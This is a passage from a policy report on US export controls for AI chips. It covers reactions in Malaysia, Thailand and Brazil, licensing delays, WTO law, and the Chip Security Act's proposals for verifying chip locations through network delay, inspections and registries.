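Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, told data centres to comply with the rule and said it would give investors clear direction, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that any data-centre tenant had illegally re-exported chips: "If they re-export, we want to know who." Companies were less sure what to do, and The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call for clearer guidance and support.

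By 1 December Johari was asking Washington for more help. In The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), he says Malaysia is struggling to enforce the new rules because it lacks proper records of who buys the chips. Malaysian customs has import declarations, but their product categories are so broad that a server full of H100s can look much like an ordinary one.

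BIS will soon have most of the information he wants. Licence applications will show which local and foreign companies are buying new chips, and the monthly reports will cover American companies. The commerce secretary can release this confidential information when that is in the national interest. Sharing it with Malaysian customs would be an easy way to make both countries' controls work better. The new records would not include chips that arrived before November 2026.

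Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament the same day that he was concerned about the restrictions. *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he was willing to accept a US condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States. He would not accept conditions that kept Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. These remarks were about chips made in Malaysia, not imported chips that need a licence, but they suggest how far he would go to meet American demands about Chinese companies.

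Thailand's Board of Investment said the rule would not affect the country because its main digital investors were American, according to bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย* (2026) ("BOI confident US chip controls will not affect Thailand"). The central bank expected a limited impact, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026).

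The Thailand Development Research Institute, a think tank, was more worried. It warned of the effect on data-centre projects worth 750 billion baht, more than $20 billion, in bangkokbiznews' *'TDRI' ชี้สหรัฐยกระดับคุมส่งออกชิป สะเทือนดาต้าเซ็นเตอร์ไทย* (2026) ("TDRI says tighter US chip controls will shake Thai data centres"). It sorted the projects into three risk groups by how much they depend on the technology and how close they are to Chinese companies.

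The two Thai assessments are compatible because American investors are exempt, so total investment may stay steady while Thai-owned companies fall behind. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) said when the rule took effect that the exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand.

It is unclear how much of the region's business is at risk. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the share of data-centre capacity linked to China at about 32% to 63%. The range is probably so wide because a data centre can have a Chinese owner, a Chinese tenant or both, and many tenants are not publicly known.

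Brazil's government said it was assessing the rule's impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) ("Lula government assesses impact of US restriction on chip imports"). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* ("US restricts chip sales to Brazil"), wrote that the rule could affect a supercomputer the federal government plans to buy and private data centres it is encouraging through a programme called Redata. Needing US permission for its own supercomputer would give the government a good reason to look for other suppliers.

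### How long a licence takes

In fiscal 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security handled nearly 38,000 licence applications across all kinds of products and took an average of 38 days to process each one. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of applications had stalled, and one official described the backlog as the longest in more than three decades.

The Gulf deals give a better idea of what a large AI order involves. Saudi Arabia's Humain waited six months for approval after announcing its agreement with Nvidia, even though the deal was high-profile and had the president's support. A medium-sized company in Penang would have less political help, but its application might be simpler.

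The time needed to review each new application may be a bigger problem than the number of applications. If each of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects needed two licences a year, BIS would receive 234 applications, well under 1% of its workload in 2023. But an official reviewing a large cluster has to trace the buyer's ownership and consult other departments, which takes much longer than checking a shipment of laboratory equipment. BIS would need more staff who understand data centres, and it needs the same people for inspections.

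Uncertainty about how long a licence will take can do more damage than the wait itself. A company that knows its licence will take 60 days can order 60 days earlier. If the wait could be anything from one to eight months, a bank may refuse to lend until the licence arrives, and Nvidia may give the company's place in the queue to another buyer. BIS could reduce this uncertainty by promising a decision within, say, 30 days on orders of fewer than 100 chips from buyers with no Chinese owners or customers.

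### Trade moving to unlisted countries

The Diffusion Rule's main advantage over the five-country list was that it applied worldwide. Under a list, a smuggler can set up a company in an unlisted country. The licence depends on where the chips are going, so even a Malaysian company could order chips for a site in the Philippines without a country licence.

A smuggling broker can register a company and rent a warehouse in a new country within weeks, while a data centre needs land, power and a year or more of construction. The list may therefore first push smugglers elsewhere while legitimate operators in Johor wait for licences. Providers with large rentals to Chinese companies gain little from moving, because § 744.24 applies to those rentals everywhere outside the United States.

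BIS can respond by adding countries, but it has to notice the problem first. It could compare a country's chip imports with its data-centre power, as investigators can for a single company such as Megaspeed. For example, 50,000 B200s need nearly 90 megawatts before cooling. If a country imports that many in a year but its new data centres have only 30 megawatts, most of the chips are in storage or somewhere else. BIS could do this every month with ordinary trade statistics, although these would miss chips that smugglers mislabel.

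The list will probably still reduce smuggling. The group accused in the Super Micro case needed a buyer that could plausibly order $2.5 billion worth of servers, and Thailand's plans for a national AI cloud made such an order more believable. A similar order from a country with no AI industry would attract attention. Moving to another country also costs smugglers money and forces them to work with people they know less well.

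### World trade law

All five countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and could bring a case against the United States there. The main treaty on trade in goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally forbids export restrictions other than taxes, which can include licences that officials are free to refuse. It also requires each member to treat exports to all other members alike. Malaysia could argue that the United States breaks both rules by requiring licences for chips going to Johor but not for those going to Manila.

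The United States would rely on the treaty's security exception, which covers action that a country "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including an "emergency in international relations". Washington has long argued that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In a 2019 case about Russia's limits on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine, a panel decided that it could check whether an emergency existed. Panels used the same approach in 2022 to reject American security arguments for tariffs on steel and aluminium.

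The United States would have a better case on chips than it had on steel, since advanced chips have clear military uses and tension with China is arguably an emergency. The exemption for American companies would be the weakest part of its defence, because it looks like commercial favouritism. American lawyers could answer that US authorities can investigate those companies more easily.

A WTO ruling might not change anything in practice. The WTO's appeals body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. A country that loses can therefore stall the ruling by appealing, as the United States did after the steel rulings. Malaysia would also be suing its main source of AI chips soon after promising to cooperate with it on export controls. Negotiating for easier licences is much more likely to get Malaysia's companies what they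 need.

### Penalties for governments

BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and has threatened several kinds of penalty. It could impose the export penalties itself under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). For example, it could lower Singapore's standing in the export regulations, which would remove licence exceptions that companies there use for many products besides AI chips.

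Import restrictions are harder, because ECRA is about exports. The president would have to use another law:

- A section of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows import controls on anyone who violates national security export controls. It could apply to a smuggling company, but not to a whole country whose government failed to stop one.
- Section 232 of the same act allows restrictions on products whose import threatens national security. Trump used it for the chip tariff of January 2026 and might be able to set a higher rate for Malaysian chips. He would have to connect it to a threat from the imports themselves.
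- Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 covers unreasonable foreign policies that burden American commerce. It requires an investigation, which often takes about a year, and lax customs checks on chips would be an unusual target.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of the 2024 cloud proposal, also lets a president block imports. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it does not authorise tariffs, so he would have to ban or limit goods instead of taxing them.

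ECRA's protection from lawsuits would not cover these measures. American importers could challenge most of them in the Court of International Trade, as they did with the emergency tariffs.

A ban on Malaysia's exports would also hurt American buyers. Malaysia supplies roughly a fifth of US semiconductor imports, mostly chips packaged and tested in factories there, many of which American companies own. The Malaysian government therefore has more reason to fear delays in US licensing than a ban on its exports.

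## The Chip Security Act: checking where chips are after sale

A licence application shows BIS where a chip is supposed to go, but not whether it is still there a year later. The Chip Security Act would require companies that export advanced AI chips to keep checking where those chips are. It is part of the final text of the defence bill for fiscal 2027, which neither chamber of Congress had passed by 9 December 2026.

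### From a separate bill to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later. That August, Huizenga tried and failed to attach it to the previous year's defence bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, but neither the full House nor the full Senate has voted on it as a separate bill.

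Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill, Faisal reported. The text published five days later would require a security mechanism for exported data-centre AI chips, according to Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) ("Three chip laws in US defence bill, existing Samsung and SK plants in China exempt"). Reuters journalists Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) wrote in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on the defence bill that week.

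### What the act would require

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered to the House defence bill in June 2026, sets out the requirements in detail. Negotiators may have changed some details since. The amendment covers the chips in 3A090, the servers in 4A090 and some related products, provided they are designed or marketed for data centres. Within a year, the commerce secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for any of these products that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether anyone has illegally diverted the product to China or another country of concern.

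Despite its name, the mechanism does not have to be inside the chip. The secretary could accept:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks based on network delay
- other methods that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the product

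Requirements could differ by region and by company. For example, Oracle might only have to certify that its chips are still in Johor, while a Malaysian competitor might have to install tracking software. The original bill, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), was stricter and would have required location verification on every covered product within 180 days.

The duty to report suspected diversion has also become weaker. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House committee approved in March, which required companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, or when they found signs of tampering. Companies would first get a reasonable time to fix faults. In the June version, the final rule "may" include this duty. This matters because a smuggled chip will usually stop responding, and BIS will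 not find out unless someone has to report it.

| Step | Deadline after enactment | Latest date if the president signs on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on which mechanisms to use | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and compulsory mechanisms | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
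| Rule requiring stronger mechanisms, if the secretary wants one | Two years after the study | 31 December 2030 |

The study of stronger mechanisms would cover ways to prevent tampering, their cost, and how much a smuggler would have to spend to defeat them on a large scale. Commerce would repeat the study every year for three years.

Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that the main deadline and the deadline for the first study are both about twice as long as in the 2025 bill. The criticism is fair, because the largest known diversion in the Super Micro case allegedly took about three weeks. But Commerce could act before the deadlines.

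A more serious gap is that the requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States. Hao Global bought its chips from American suppliers and then smuggled them out. A company doing the same in 2028 could still buy chips with no security mechanism, because the seller would think they would stay in the country.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would require ten more BIS employees and cost the agency $12 million through 2031. This includes writing the rules, handling licences and reporting to Congress. Ten people could probably do that work, but not also investigate thousands of chips that had stopped responding.

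### Measuring distance by delay

Signals take time to travel, so a quick answer from a chip shows that it must be nearby. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how chips could answer challenges from "landmark" servers at known locations. One check works like this:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it, and sends the result back.
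3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which confirms that this particular chip answered.
4. The operator converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The random number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

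A 10 ms round trip therefore means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The time the chip takes to sign the number can only make it look further away than it is.

The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore. If a chip answers a server in Singapore in less than 20 ms, the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. A chip in neighbouring Johor should answer within a few milliseconds. Bangkok is only about 800 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need an answer within 8 ms. Hanoi is little more than 100 km from the border, which leaves about 1 ms, and delays in ordinary network equipment could use that up.

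Real networks make the results less precise because cables rarely run in straight lines and routers add delays. Bangkok is about 1,400 km from Singapore, so the fastest possible round trip is 14 ms. If the signal takes 30 ms, the formula gives a maximum distance of 3,000 km, and Guangzhou is also within that range. Putting a landmark server in Bangkok solves this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but relatively imprecise.

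An operator could narrow the area by assuming typical network speeds instead of the fastest possible one, but this would make the check easier to cheat. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a private high-speed line could make a chip seem closer than it is. The strict limit, which assumes the fastest speed, is much harder to beat, because even a signal travelling through air, at about 300 km per millisecond, would only increase it from 1,000 km to 1,500 km. However, a smuggler who controlled a landmark server could falsify the times, so using several servers would be safer.

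### What a location check can and cannot show

A fast answer to a server far from where a chip is supposed to be proves that the chip has moved. If a server in Hong Kong gets a signed answer in 4 ms, the chip is within 400 km of Hong Kong and cannot be in Johor, about 2,600 km away. A slow answer does not prove that a chip has moved, because a busy network can cause the same delay. A competent smuggler would block such messages, so investigators would more often have to work from a chip's failure to reply.

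A chip can stop responding for innocent reasons. If only one does, it has probably failed, but 500 that stop responding on the same night warrant an inquiry. Some secure data centres have no outside connection and would need audits instead.

Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip. A check on a GPU in Johor returns the same location whether the user is a Malaysian hospital or ByteDance. The defence bill covers rentals separately. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Busan Ilbo reports that the requirement would apply to Chinese companies that use advanced chips abroad above a certain scale. If the bill passes, BIS would no longer have to rely only on its November rule to restrict large rentals.

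The checks work only once a chip is running and connected to a network, so they would not detect diversion from a warehouse or during shipping. Physical trackers can help detect such diversion. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers they considered likely to be diverted.

Signed answers could have exposed the replica servers in the Super Micro case, because a replica can carry a genuine-looking serial number but has no chip with the key needed to sign an answer.

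### Nvidia's own location software

Developers have shown that a basic form of the method works on H100s, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Nvidia has since built its own version, which estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. The company announced the software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

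A year later the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States, as 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화"* ("Nvidia blocks Chinese detour for AI chips: 'location checks compulsory'"). Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites.

This deployment is real but still small. If all 100,000 GPUs were as fast as the B200, they would equal about 250,000 H100s, or just over 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents King counted as sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Nvidia does not appear to have published how accurate the software is or whether it has found any diverted chips.

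The new requirement would cover companies like Megaspeed, which had imported many more chips than Nvidia found installed on its visits. It is less likely to catch a buyer that plans to send all its chips to China and never installs the software. Nvidia could refuse to sell to that buyer again, but this would not recover the first shipment. A legal duty to report chips that send no signal would at least give BIS an early warning.

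### Random inspections, returned chips and a registry

Inspectors do not have to check every chip if they choose the sample themselves. If a share *p* of a company's chips is missing and an inspector picks *n* chips at random from a large fleet, then:

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 10% of the chips are missing, checking 30 at random gives a 96% chance of finding the problem. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%. Random inspections are good at catching the large diversions that matter most, even with the few officers BIS has abroad. Rehman points out that the act mentions "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits. A company that knows the date can borrow machines or prepare replicas.

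Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips instead. Owners would have 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check it and send it back. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 GPUs. At $2 an hour, a week without one chip would cost its owner about $336 in lost rent. The disruption would be greater with Nvidia's newest rack systems, because several processors share a board.

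A smuggler could still meet the deadline by flying a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in a few hours. Requiring the owner to use an established courier would make it harder to send the chip directly from China. Asking for 30 chips at once would also be much harder to get around than asking for one.

All these methods work better with a registry of serial numbers, owners and locations. Without one, an inspector may not know how many chips a site should have. The June text allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep such a record and demand information from anyone in the supply chain. A registry could reveal a chip that two companies claim to own, or one that a distributor resold without telling anyone. But a false entry could stay in the registry for years unless someone checked the chip itself.

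| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network delay | Running chips that are too far away, or have stopped answering | Chips in storage; who is using a chip | Under $1 million for firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers |
| Random inspection | Missing or fake machines | Chips that leave after the visit | Trained staff and travel |
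| Random returns | Missing or fake chips | A chip flown back in time | Secure storage and trained staff at US offices |
| Registry | Conflicting records and unreported sales | False entries | Collecting and updating records |

The cost estimates for network-delay checks come from Avellar and Grunewald. Even $12.5 million a year is less than the price of 400 GPUs at roughly $34,000 each. The cheapest approach is to run delay checks continuously, send inspectors where the results look wrong, and make a few random visits to catch companies that have learned to pass the remote checks.

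### The dispute over built-in tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's trade group, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's use of Fleet Intelligence on more than 100,000 GPUs is better evidence than either the association's statement or Foster's, and it suggests that basic location checks are feasible.

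Security is a better objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that the chips run, including those of US allies. Any software that answers outside messages can contain mistakes. A leaked database could also show competitors how many chips a company has and where they are. Engineers can reduce the first risk by giving the location software access only to the signing key and the network, and the second by storing as little data as possible.

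Nvidia has said that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The June text of the bill does not direct the secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would disable a chip outside an approved area) or physical changes to hardware. But it does not ban them either, and it preserves the secretary's other enforcement powers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, therefore overstates the protection in *The Chip Security Act* when it says that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. Congress could answer Nvidia's objection more convincingly with a clear prohibition.

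Foreign buyers may worry that a future government would expand tracking into remote control of their chips. A company in Riyadh or Jakarta could reasonably prefer a supplier that did not report its chips' locations to Americans, though for now few alternatives are as good as Nvidia's. Letting buyers choose audits would help. Commerce could also make licences easier to get for chips with security mechanisms, which the June text asks the secretary to consider. If foreign chips became a serious alternative, the secretary could waive the requirements under certain conditions, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

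In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, citing American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The June text, read literally, would also require a security mechanism for H200s that BIS licenses for sale to China, which could give Beijing another reason to keep them out. Beijing's opposition would matter much less for smuggled chips, whose buyers already ignore both governments' rules.

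The act would do little about chips that are already abroad, including the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had sent to China by the end of 2025. It would apply to these chips only if someone reexported or transferred them. Nvidia could offer a software update for older models, but smugglers would have no reason to install it, and an owner who had installed it might be able to go back to an earlier version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the H100's protection against such rollbacks as probably not secure enough.
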